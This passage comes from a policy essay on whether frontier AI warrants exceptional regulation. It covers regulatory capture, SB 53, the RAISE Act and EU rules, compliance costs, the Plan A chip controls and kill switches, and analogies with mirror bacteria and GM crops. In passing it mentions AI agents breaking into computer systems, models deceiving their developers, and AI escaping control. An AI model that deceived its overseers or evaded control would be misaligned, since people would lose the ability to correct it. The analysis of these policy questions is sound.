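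He also says that anyone who wants a regulation should first identify a market failure. Exceptionalists can do that, because the risk that a developer kills bystanders and can never pay for the damage is a textbook externality. They have more trouble with his point about limited information. One reader of his essay agreed that governments would regulate AI badly and so preferred an international pause, which requires less technical judgement than a detailed rule book.

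Cochrane's rule has its own drawback. He believes Covid almost certainly came from an engineered virus, which remains disputed, and writes that gain-of-function research turned out to be what needed regulating. But a strict policy of waiting for experience would have ruled out regulating that research until after the pandemic had begun. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) also argues that the law must not chase technology, however fast it moves. Both positions assume that people will still be able to correct mistakes after making them.

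### Four ways for rules to backfire

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* is more alarming for exceptionalists, because it argues that heavy rules could raise the extinction risk they worry about. It consists of four short stories, which its author offers as patterns rather than forecasts.

In one, an engineer on a safety team suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities, but her manager orders her to work only on getting it past the regulator. The regulator objects that the model is worse at recognising people with facial tattoos. The safety rules are out of date because Congress passed them before a key technical advance. Her company therefore obeys the law by doing less useful safety work.

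In another story, the agency denies a small group computing power for a harmless study of how models work, but approves huge training runs by large laboratories and defence contractors. It has known those companies for years, and its forms suit their kind of request. The essay compares this to American environmental law, which gives oil and gas projects exemptions that many renewable projects don't get.

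The remaining stories concern much stricter laws. In one, a frightening film leads the United States to shut down its AI laboratories, and researchers move to countries that care less about safety. Within one to four years the danger is as close as before, and most of the safety work done on weak American systems in the meantime is useless. In the other, a licence requirement for models above some level of computing power eliminates freely available models. Everyone has to buy from a few companies, which eventually produce more than half of American manufactured goods.

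These failures have different causes, so no single remedy would prevent them all. A law limited to catastrophic risks would avoid the argument about facial tattoos but could still become outdated. Exempting small experiments would help the research group. Research would be less likely to move abroad if other countries adopted the same restrictions, which is why Yudkowsky asks for a worldwide moratorium. The licensing problem is the hardest to avoid, because any rule strict enough to stop dangerous models from spreading would also give an advantage to whoever is still allowed to build them.

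### Flawed rules against none

Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued with Tabarrok's readers about how large the risk must be, accepted much of this criticism of government. He replied that flawed regulation may still be better than none if the companies are otherwise likely to cause a disaster. He preferred simple rules that would be hard to capture.

Simple rules offer some protection because they leave officials fewer decisions for a company to influence. If a law says that every developer above a certain size must publish its test results, anyone can see whether a company has done so. If it says that developers must take "appropriate" precautions, the company's lawyers and a few officials will settle what that means, mostly in private. But companies can also lobby the legislators who write a simple rule, and a fixed threshold will miss dangerous models below it.

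Richard Ngo answered that capture has been little studied. George Stigler and other economists have written about it for half a century, so he presumably meant capture in AI policy, where the point is reasonable. People proposed agencies for AI well before anyone had worked out which of the agencies' powers a company could most easily turn to its advantage.

Another retort was that companies have short horizons too. An AI laboratory has to raise money every year and fears that a rival will release a better model next month. Pointing out the government's faults therefore isn't enough to make the case against regulation, though this doesn't show that a government would do better. A short-sighted official may still restrain a short-sighted company, because the company loses money when it waits, while the official is blamed for a disaster. Regulatory capture is dangerous because it would remove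 this difference in incentives.

The industry's behaviour so far fits Tabarrok's account better than Cochrane's. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, which applied only to very expensive models. If large developers mainly wanted rules to keep out competitors, they should have welcomed it. Companies with billions of dollars at stake have mostly tried to weaken AI laws, which should reassure people worried about cartels but is a problem for exceptionalists, who need strict laws.

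### Dean Ball's exception

Dean Ball accepts much of the public choice critique but still wants one kind of AI regulation. In his Hyperdimensional essay he opposes taxes meant to protect jobs, court rulings that second-guess how engineers design algorithms, and rules on algorithmic discrimination, pricing and misinformation. He also opposes pauses and bans, and would repeal whole areas of existing law so that robots and self-driving cars can spread.

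His exception is for catastrophic risks, meaning extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing advanced AI, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and power plants. He explicitly excludes the possibility that an AI system might want to kill or enslave humanity, because he is sceptical of existential risk. He is therefore not a full exceptionalist, though he supports some of the same policies.

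Ball gives four reasons. The first three are that catastrophes are very bad, that defending the country is one of the main reasons to have a state, and that developers have too little incentive to prevent damage they could never pay for. The fourth, a practical reason that he thinks may matter most, is that once AI models can serve as weapons, national security officials will get involved whatever libertarians say. He fears these officials will try to keep the technology for themselves. He would rather define a limited role for the state early than deny the danger and lose the argument later.

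Ball therefore wants private institutions to stand between the government and the laboratories, giving officials some real influence over safety without letting them run the companies. This might reduce political interference, but it wouldn't eliminate capture. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid private agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Ball's plan would need some way to stop developers from choosing the most lenient institution.

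Ball's practical argument is useful to exceptionalists because, if the state is going to intervene anyway, the alternative to a careful law is a hasty one. Alexander makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten, warning that even a small AI disaster could bring an overreaction like the one that hit aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Neither argument justifies strict rules by itself, since officials can also use an early law as the basis for a harsher one.

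After the governor vetoed SB 1047, Ball and Kokotajlo wrote Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), which they discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. They asked developers to disclose important new abilities, the goals and rules they train into their models, and their reasons for thinking the models safe. They also asked developers to protect employees who report problems. Because these requirements give officials very little discretion, someone who fears captured agencies and someone who fears superintelligence could agree on them.

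### Laws already in force or on the way

California and New York have passed laws close to what Ball and Kokotajlo wanted, and the European Union has gone further. The table lists their main provisions.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations | Nearly the same developers | All general-purpose models, with stricter duties generally above 10²⁵ operations |
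| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Document models, respect copyright and summarise training data; for the largest models, also test for and reduce serious risks |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay, for the largest models |
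| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Starting date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

The state laws are milder than summaries of them often suggest. SB 53 lets a developer choose its own tests and decide how much risk is acceptable, but the developer must publish its methods and follow them. Neither state can block the sale of a model. The European Commission can't require approval before a release either, but it can order a developer to reduce a serious risk and ultimately restrict or withdraw a model.

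New York's law also shows how lobbying and negotiation can weaken a rule. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after securing changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Tabarrok would expect this. Hochul's defenders can argue that nobody knew how to judge an "unreasonable" risk, and that matching state laws are easier to follow.

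There is little early evidence about the laws' effects. Large developers have published the safety frameworks that California requires. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. Outsiders could make this accusation only because the company had published its promises, so disclosure worked as intended. The dispute also gives companies a reason to promise less, since SB 53 requires them to follow whatever they publish.

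SB 53 was already in force when AI agents broke into real computer systems in 2026. It couldn't have been expected to prevent that, but it might not even require developers to report such a case. The incidents it covers mostly involve death, injury, catastrophic harm or a model that deceives its own developer, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not count. The fines are also tiny for these companies, since $1 million is one part in 25,000 of the cost of a $25 billion training run.

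In Europe, most leading developers signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply with the rules. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, though the law still applies to both. Some companies have released AI products later in Europe than elsewhere, but they have often blamed privacy or competition law, so these delays are weak evidence about the effects of the rules for general-purpose models. It is too early to tell whether any of the three laws has made a catastrophe less likely. The laws have not yet caused the severe harm that critics of regulation predict, perhaps because they require so little.

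### What compliance costs

Alexander estimated that safety laws would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training a frontier model. He started from the yearly budgets of two non-profits that test AI systems, which he put at $5 million for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research, then allowed for higher salaries at large companies, staff time and delay. He calculated that even if later laws doubled that to 2 per cent, a ten-to-one American lead over China in computing power would fall only to about 9.8 to one.

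In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan agrees with many of Alexander's points but thinks Alexander is measuring the wrong thing. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, work in its legal department. Krishnan argues that they slow the business down by much more than 2.5 per cent, because other employees have to wait for them, change plans and avoid trouble. Compliance work might also put off some of the young engineers the laboratories want to hire. He expects the burden to grow over time, as it did in banking after 2008.

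Delay could easily cost more than testing. A developer that releases a model every year loses almost 4 per cent of its time if a law adds two weeks to each release. But Alexander's 1 per cent already allows for some delay, and Krishnan gives no figure of his own. Krishnan grants that Facebook presumably keeps its lawyers because they prevent enough trouble to justify their cost. The two men disagree mainly about how much the law will slow people who aren't doing the tests, and neither has measured this. Krishnan accepts that whistleblower protection and testing before release can help, and says most current proposals don't yet slow developers badly.

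The largest cost figures come from *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) and concern different laws. Rinehart, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, examined two California privacy rules that might apply to as many as 52,326 businesses. One requires companies to assess the risks of using personal data. The other requires them to tell customers about automated decisions on matters such as loans and jobs, and to let them opt out. City Journal presented a range from his article, $4 billion to $177 billion, as the cost of complying with "existing AI regulation".

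The two ends of that range measure different things. The $4 billion is a ten-year cost for the risk assessments, based on the state's own figures. The $177 billion is Grok's highest estimate for the automated-decision rule. Grok was one of three chatbots that Rinehart asked to act as a compliance officer. He describes all the estimates as "heroic". None of them covers SB 53, the RAISE Act or any other law on frontier safety.

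Both numbers also appear to be about nine times too high. California's economists put the cost of the risk assessments at $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year. Ten years would therefore cost no more than 207 + 9 × 62 = $765 million, yet Rinehart's upper figure on the same assumptions is $7 billion. His results match those obtained by adding up all ten years' costs and then multiplying the total by 9.16, the factor that converts a yearly payment into a ten-year value at a 2 per cent discount rate. That calculation treats the ten-year total as a yearly cost. Without the multiplication, his range would be roughly $0.5 billion to a little under $20 billion.

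Only one rule in Rinehart's article resembles frontier regulation. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most powerful models report to it every three months. It expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours each. Industry groups called that far too low, and the chatbot Claude estimated 1,140 hours for the first year. At the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers, 1,140 hours would cost about $115,000. That supports Alexander's view that the paperwork is cheap for companies of this size, but it doesn't address Krishnan's complaint, which is about everything the paperwork delays.

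O'Keefe and Frazier argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that future AI systems could do many compliance tasks cheaply and on their own, which would ease the trade-off between safety and innovation. This would help most with routine records and reports. It is less reassuring for the rules that exceptionalists care about, since a developer would be relying on AI to help show that AI is safe.

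## Whether controls on AI would create dangerous state power

The AI laws now in force require too little to threaten anyone's liberty. But a treaty that stopped large training runs would need inspectors, records of who owns which chips and some way to switch the chips off, and the officials who held those powers might never give them up. Exceptionalists want to delay AI because a mistake with it could be permanent. A mistake in setting up the controls could be permanent too, so option value, the value of keeping a choice open, is a reason both to delay AI and to avoid setting up the controls.

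### Schneider-Joseph's argument

Schneider-Joseph was answering people who present a choice between a very large risk of catastrophe and a delay that hardly matters by cosmic standards. He argues that the harm from a delay depends on how governments bring it about, and that some of the proposals would require control of the world's computing power. He thinks whoever ran such a regime would be very powerful, both because the controls would have to be severe and because computing is so important. Rulers could use that power to make their rule permanent, he argues, especially when democracies are already weakening. He adds that a permanent tyranny might be worse than extinction, because it could contain vast suffering. He concludes that strict controls probably create more risk than they remove, whereas Soares, by his account, thinks they reduce the risk.

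The premise about power is hard to dispute, but the conclusion is weaker because he estimates neither risk and the argument requires the tyranny to last. Arms control agreements often don't last. Alexander notes that the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites Plan A's own estimate that its proposed deal between the United States and China has roughly a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. But even after a treaty ended, a government could keep the domestic powers the treaty had justified.

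The longer the controls last, the greater the risk that somebody will seize them permanently. If that risk were 1 per cent a year, it would reach about 10 per cent over ten years and about 40 per cent over fifty. Nobody knows the real yearly figure, but the objection applies more strongly to a moratorium with no end date, such as Yudkowsky's, than to one that lasts a decade.

### What Plan A would control

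The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A partly to avoid dictatorship, the outcome of one of the two endings in its earlier scenario, AI 2027. Under the plan, factories that make AI chips and the buyers of those chips would register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need further permission to resell. Data centres would have to register and show inspectors that they were secure against hacking. Their chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that let either the United States or China halt the chips' work at any time, and data centres would use cruder kill switches until the software was ready. Any data centre that trained AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, and be able to prove that it was running the code it claimed.

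The two governments would also have to find existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and many of the others are traceable through sales records. Alexander's introduction to the plan reports that its authors expect to locate 98.5 per cent. They calculate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Planned Obsolescence quotes the plan's central rule as "We'll agree to let each other see all the AI research". The countries would then discuss what to ban.

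The controls would later extend beyond chips. *Plan A by AI 2040* describes a stage when countries confine AI-run industry to monitored zones and cap the number of robots. The American cap for 2032 is 80 million, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

Around 2040, once people were very certain that AI systems were aligned, they would give those systems final authority over things like nuclear weapons, so that nobody could use them in a coup. Human governments would keep control of ordinary policy. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the decade before superintelligence as "keeping the whole thing reversible". But the handover at the end would be very hard to reverse, and its safety would depend on whether people had judged the AI systems correctly.

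### The comparison with controlled medicines

Some critics called these rules Orwellian. Alexander replied in July 2026 with *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which compares the chip rules with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Doctors and patients put up with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional crippling shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax costs only $14, and most people who don't make or take these drugs never notice the rules.

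Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of regulatory annoyance among American industries, and raise chip prices by perhaps a few per cent. The percentiles are very rough. His first estimate was a move from the 40th to the 75th, a chip expert's was from the 20th to the 95th, and the AI model Claude Fable's was from the 60th to the 97th.

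Alexander's comparison with drug regulation shows that a government can inspect an industry closely without inspecting everyone. It is a weaker answer to Schneider-Joseph's worry about the power that comes from controlling an important resource. A government could not paralyse a rival country by cutting off its supply of a drug such as Xanax, but it might do so by halting the chips if that country's economy ran on AI. The comparison may also reassure exceptionalists less than Alexander intends, because they think drug rules already do too much harm.

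Alexander also argues that the United States has already adopted many such controls. By his account, rules from January 2026 require chipmakers to check the identity of their customers and their customers' customers, certify that the chips are physically secure, and send chips to an outside laboratory for performance tests. Customers must also promise to tell the US government if they disclose the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any model they train on the chips. Alexander had seen no objections to these rules from people who called Plan A a threat to freedom. But he says the rules were part of a scheme to sell certain chips to China. Conditions on sales to a rival are a weak precedent for inspecting every large data centre at home, and none of the rules he lists lets a foreign government switch chips off.

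Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objected that Plan A's inspections would catch a country breaking the deal but wouldn't prevent a government from abusing its new powers. He was particularly concerned about network taps, which monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argued that the American government can already see inside data centres if it wants to, and that a president can take over a company under the Defense Production Act or block its models with export controls. It proposed using the taps to show the public and foreign governments what American officials can already see.

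This is a reasonable answer to concerns about information, but it doesn't address the power to halt chips. A government that has to invoke an emergency law each time it wants to halt them is also more constrained than one that already has the equipment installed.

### How the controls might spread

AI chips have many lawful uses, so supporters of AI controls rely on the price and scale of data-centre hardware to keep the rules from affecting ordinary people. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. The largest successful training run on scattered hardware reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips.

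This margin would shrink if people bought many more devices. Under the proposal, governments would act once production of consumer hardware was heading for about twice its current level, which at present growth rates would be in the mid-2030s. They would either sell a limited number of permits or have manufacturers redesign chips so that they couldn't train AI. Alexander points out that people would pay a tax rather than apply for a licence. Even so, rules that first applied to warehouses full of chips would by then affect the price or design of laptops.

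Better training methods would shrink the margin too. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halved every year, the 5 to 10 per cent would fall to between 0.16 and 0.31 per cent after five years. Alexander admits that stopping this trend entirely might require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". Plan A would instead slow it where that was easy, and aim to have alignment solved before dangerous training needed so few chips that anyone could hide it.

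Some people who fear AI would go further. In the comments on the plan's announcement, *AI 2040*, one reader wanted governments to restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances and make spreading it a serious crime. One of the plan's authors replied that this would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to it if there was political will and a way to limit the harm. That exchange supports Schneider-Joseph's fear better than the chip rules do, because it shows how quickly a limit on hardware can lead to a proposed limit on speech.

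### Open-weight models

Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Anyone can download such a model and run it privately, so its developer can't make users keep the safeguards or cut off someone who is planning an attack. Officials wouldn't search people's computers for older models. Alexander considers the ban a real loss of freedom, but thinks companies may be releasing few such models by then anyway. The newest open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and companies may not give away a model that cost $10 billion.

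The loss would be larger for people who care about privacy. A medium-sized company can run an open-weight model on its own servers without showing its data to anyone. In the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one participant compared this to strong encryption, which helps even people who don't use it, because they can switch to it if they need to, and its users don't look suspicious when enough people use it.

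Plan A would make developers publish their research, so that any company with enough chips could build a comparable model. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter of the leading laboratory's computing power. This would make it harder for one government to censor AI, though users would still depend on some company to run the model. Alexander mainly worries that a less idealistic government would ban open-weight models and never require developers to publish their research.

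Another participant in the discussion thought this would happen to any such plan, because a plan that spreads power can always be changed slightly to leave it with the people carrying out the plan, who have every reason to prefer that version. A Plan A author answered that power can be concentrated to different degrees, and that a group of governments, some of them democracies, would be far less bad than a single dictator. In an earlier comment, a Plan A author had said that rival proposals could turn authoritarian too, and that Plan A would still work fairly well without the ban. When someone predicted that terrorists would then engineer pandemics, the reply was that they probably would eventually, but better defences might prevent the worst outcomes.

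The fear that legislators would adopt only part of the proposal is hard to answer, because ordinary self-interest would be enough to make it happen. They could put both parts in one law and make the ban lapse if companies stopped publishing their research. A later government could repeal that condition, but it would have to do so openly.

### Power without controls

Leaving AI unregulated could also produce a dictatorship. Alexander thinks that without controls, one company may reach superintelligence first, or win the market and collect most of the money now paid to workers. The government might then seize the company or gradually merge with it. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders, but sufficiently capable AI could replace them. AI itself may therefore do more than chip inspections to make a dictatorship permanent.

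Mowshowitz quotes a similar argument from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who thinks Plan A's critics overlook how much power superintelligence itself would concentrate. Buterin thinks their position makes sense if AI is a normal technology but not if superintelligence could arrive by 2030, and he doesn't know which is true. The technology writer Ramez Naam, who calls Plan A "a recipe for authoritarianism", likewise said that evidence of a rapid takeoff and a loss of control would change his mind. Much of the disagreement about liberty therefore comes from different expectations of how capable AI will become.

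Buterin also points out that some off switches concentrate power much more than others. Plan A includes a threat of mutual destruction, in which any of a few powers could shut down computing everywhere, including its own. He considers this much safer than a switch that lets officials cut off people they dislike while exempting themselves.

*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that a shared switch would let each country cripple the other's economy, with no agreed procedure for settling disputes first. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would disagree about whether an AI system was about to escape control. A government might therefore expect its rival to use the switch for some unrelated advantage, and refuse to sign the agreement.

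### Vague safety powers

In early 2026 the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries, because the company wouldn't allow its models to carry out mass surveillance or control autonomous weapons. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argued that this should worry people who want AI safety laws, because terms like "catastrophic risk" are so vague that a later leader could redefine them. If a model refused a government order it judged wrong, for example, officials could call that an autonomy risk and ban the model. The department had already threatened Anthropic with two laws written for other purposes, one to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of military equipment and the other to direct steel mills during the Korean War.

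Plan A cites powers like these to argue that it would add little to what a president can already do. Patel's point still holds, because a law written for AI would give officials a firmer legal basis than one written for steel mills. Exceptionalists can reduce the danger by defining a regulator's powers narrowly. A cap on the computing power used in training would be much harder to misuse in the way Patel fears than the power to decide whether each model is "safe", because the cap doesn't depend on how a model responds to an official.

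### What verification could settle

Physical inspections could begin immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure no one removes any. This would intrude very little on the people using the chips, but it also wouldn't reveal whether someone was training a forbidden model.

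Checking the work itself requires new equipment, which Alexander thinks could be ready in one to two years. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimates that the initial hardware would cost under $10 billion and that each new data centre would cost 0.1 to 1 per cent more. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also says verification may be workable, but discusses two difficulties. A country that reveals enough to satisfy its rival may expose its secrets, and it is hard to prove that something isn't happening.

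A device that could show that a chip wasn't training a forbidden model, without revealing anything else, would remove much of Schneider-Joseph's objection. He searched for such a method and doubts that one exists. If engineers built such a device and independent experts failed to defeat it, governments could enforce a limit without reading anyone's data. But if the only reliable method was to examine all the code and traffic, his objection would grow stronger as more hospitals and banks came to depend on the chips.

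Engineers could also find out whether a mechanism can halt all the chips at once without letting anyone single out a particular customer. How much hidden computing power would be dangerous matters just as much. If a secret project could succeed with far less than 1.5 per cent of the world's chips, inspecting the known data centres would not be enough, and governments would have to search much more widely or let the controls lapse.

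## Is the exception special pleading?

Controls that might end in dictatorship need a better justification than a feeling that AI is different. Critics make two charges that people often confuse, inconsistency and special pleading. Someone is inconsistent if they accept a principle that treats two cases alike but still judge the cases differently. Special pleading means exempting a favoured case from a general rule without a relevant difference to justify it. A teacher who fails every late essay except her nephew's is guilty of special pleading, unless she accepted his because he was in hospital and would do the same for any other pupil.

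A rule that governments should regulate only technologies with two-letter names would be consistent but arbitrary, because the length of a name has nothing to do with why anyone opposes regulation. Exceptionalists oppose most regulation because consent, lawsuits and trial and error usually handle harm with fewer drawbacks. A difference between AI and other technologies is therefore relevant only if it stops those alternatives from working. To avoid special pleading, exceptionalists also have to accept this test before they know which technologies meet it, and follow it even when they dislike the result.

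### Six conditions

The arguments for the exception combine into one principle. Governments should regulate an activity strictly, before any harm occurs, only if:

- it could seriously harm people who did not consent to it;
- those responsible could not compensate the victims;
- the harm would be irreversible;
- people could not learn to prevent it from smaller failures that they survive;
- those who decide whether to go ahead have private incentives to take too much risk;
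- an enforceable rule would reduce the risk.

The table applies these conditions to the cases that come up most often in the dispute.

| Activity | No consent | No compensation | Irreversible | No survivable failures | Private incentives | Enforceable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Rarely | Sometimes | Only for patients | No | Yes | Yes |
| New housing | Slightly | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
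| Nuclear power | Yes | In a bad accident | Locally | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | In a large war | Partly | No, states build them | Partly |
| Gain-of-function research | Yes | Yes | For the worst pathogens | Mostly no | Partly | Partly |
| Frontier AI | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | For now |

The six conditions mostly support the distinction exceptionalists draw between AI and other fields. Patients choose their own medicines, new flats do neighbours little harm, and reactor accidents are local disasters that engineers can study. But AI meets all six conditions only if its failures would be irreversible and no smaller failures would come first. Someone who expects small, correctable failures can accept the principle and still reject the exception for AI.

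The principle is too narrow because it excludes nuclear weapons. Almost everyone wants strict control of them, but no company builds them for profit on its own initiative. The condition about private incentives should cover anyone who gains from a risk that falls mostly on others, including generals and presidents. The principle would then also cover military AI, which many proposed rules leave out.

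### Mirror bacteria

A principle is more convincing if it leads to a sensible answer in a case its advocates did not have in mind, such as mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. None exists, and evolution could not produce one because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once, but a laboratory might eventually build one.

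*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in December 2024 by 38 scientists, warns against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that normally lets immune cells display fragments of an invader, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut and are cleared by the immune system, but mirror bacteria that got in the same way might multiply unchecked.

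Mirror bacteria might also spread in the wild. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them. They could live on nutrients that have no mirror form, as the common gut bacterium E. coli can. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. New antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems.

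If this analysis is right, mirror bacteria clearly meet the conditions on consent, compensation and irreversibility. Small failures would teach little. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a report by RAND, a policy research institute, which warns that containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment. Private incentives to build a mirror bacterium are weak, because mirror molecules made by other means could serve most of the same purposes. A rule looks enforceable for now, since building one would take many difficult and expensive steps. Adamala and colleagues would forbid the late steps, such as making a complete mirror genome, but allow research on individual mirror molecules.

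This conclusion is more persuasive because of who accepts it. Most of the 38 were sceptical at first, and Katarzyna Adamala had herself tried to create mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Jason Crawford, who wants lighter regulation of reactors and drugs, also supports a ban. In The Roots of Progress' *Biological risk from the mirror world*, he calls it "pruning off a relatively small branch of the tech tree" to avoid an existential risk. He regards the risks of AI as largely speculative, so his support shows that someone who generally believes in progress can accept a narrow exception without having AI in mind.

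Crawford also considers how much people lose through a restriction, which the six conditions leave out. He wrote in his newsletter, The Roots of Progress, that stopping a narrow line of research with no major applications requires much less evidence than slowing economic growth worldwide. He was comparing mirror bacteria with climate policy, but the losses from halting frontier AI would also be closer to those from slowing growth. The principle therefore needs a further requirement, that the reduction in risk be worth what people give up. Stopping mirror bacteria research easily meets this requirement, while halting frontier AI does so only if the risk from AI is large enough.

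The warning quickly had effects. *How to Safely Study "Mirror Life"* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025) reports that scientists have widely stopped studying mirror organisms, and *Danger in the mirror* (The Biologist) says that several American funders won't pay for attempts to create them. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board asked for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) expects that this might happen in ten to 30 years. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (The Straits Times) reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. But no binding worldwide ban exists, and restrictions on public funding don't apply to most private work.

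Scientists also disagree about how early to stop mirror-life research. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, says in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others think a broad moratorium on early research would be premature and could hold back medicine. John Evans and four colleagues, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, prefer a series of decision points to a ban. But biologists can name steps that are needed to make a mirror bacterium but not most useful mirror molecules. AI developers have no comparable list, because the same training run can produce both useful and dangerous abilities.

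### Modified crops and the limits of precaution

Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, and four co-authors defended a similar exception in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They would forbid an action suspected of severe worldwide harm unless scientists were nearly certain it was safe. They apply this rule only to ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and allows no recovery. For local harm, they favour ordinary cost-benefit analysis and learning from mistakes.

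Taleb and his co-authors argue that even a small risk of ruin becomes large when it is taken repeatedly. If an activity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin each time, the chance that it has done so after 10,000 times is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and after 50,000 times it is over 99 per cent. They conclude that societies should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable. They also treat the harm from ruin as infinite, so no benefit can outweigh it.

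"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" exempts small-scale nuclear energy because its accidents are local and well studied. It would apply the principle to nuclear energy on a large scale, which is awkward for exceptionalists who want many more reactors. It would ban genetically modified crops entirely. Modified plants can breed with wild ones, so nobody can recall the new genes. By 2014 almost 90 per cent of American maize was modified, and maize is in many processed foods. The paper considers traditional breeding safer because a harmful variety usually dies out locally before it spreads.

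This line between reactors and crops is hard to defend. The argument shows that a modified gene could spread everywhere, but not that it would cause ruin. A gene for resistance to weedkiller might reach weeds on several continents and cost farmers a lot of money without threatening the food supply. The paper also cites the danger of monoculture, growing one crop over large areas, and uses the nineteenth-century potato famine as an example, but those potatoes came from conventional breeding. Breeders have also used radiation for decades to cause random mutations in crops, which bypasses slow natural selection much as genetic modification does.

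The calculation about repetition treats every planting as an independent risk. But a variety of maize that is harmless one season is probably harmless the next, so the main uncertainty is whether the variety is harmless at all, which researchers can study. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. Taleb and colleagues would rightly answer that a lack of observed harm doesn't rule out hidden risk. But they would need a very long record before trusting a crop, and no new crop can have one.

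Treating ruin as infinitely bad causes another problem, because a ban can also carry some tiny chance of ruin, for example if hunger led to nuclear war. With infinite expected harm on both sides, the principle gives no answer. The paper rejects the appeal to famine as "deceitful" and compares it to urging the poor to play Russian roulette. It also points to cheaper remedies for hunger. That is a fair reply about hunger, but it doesn't solve the problem of comparing two infinite harms.

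Under the six conditions, exceptionalists can leave modified crops largely unregulated, because an irreversible change is not the same as irreversible harm, and decades of farming have produced problems that people survived. The case should still caution them, because it is easy to go from "this could spread everywhere" to "this could destroy everything", and the argument about AI includes a similar step.

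### Climate change and dimming the sun

Greenhouse gas emissions also meet several of the conditions, which may be awkward for some exceptionalists. They harm people abroad and people not yet born, no company could pay for all the damage, much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and each emitter gains by continuing to emit. The main difference from the feared AI catastrophe is that climate damage builds up over decades, so governments can respond to the early harm before the worst arrives.

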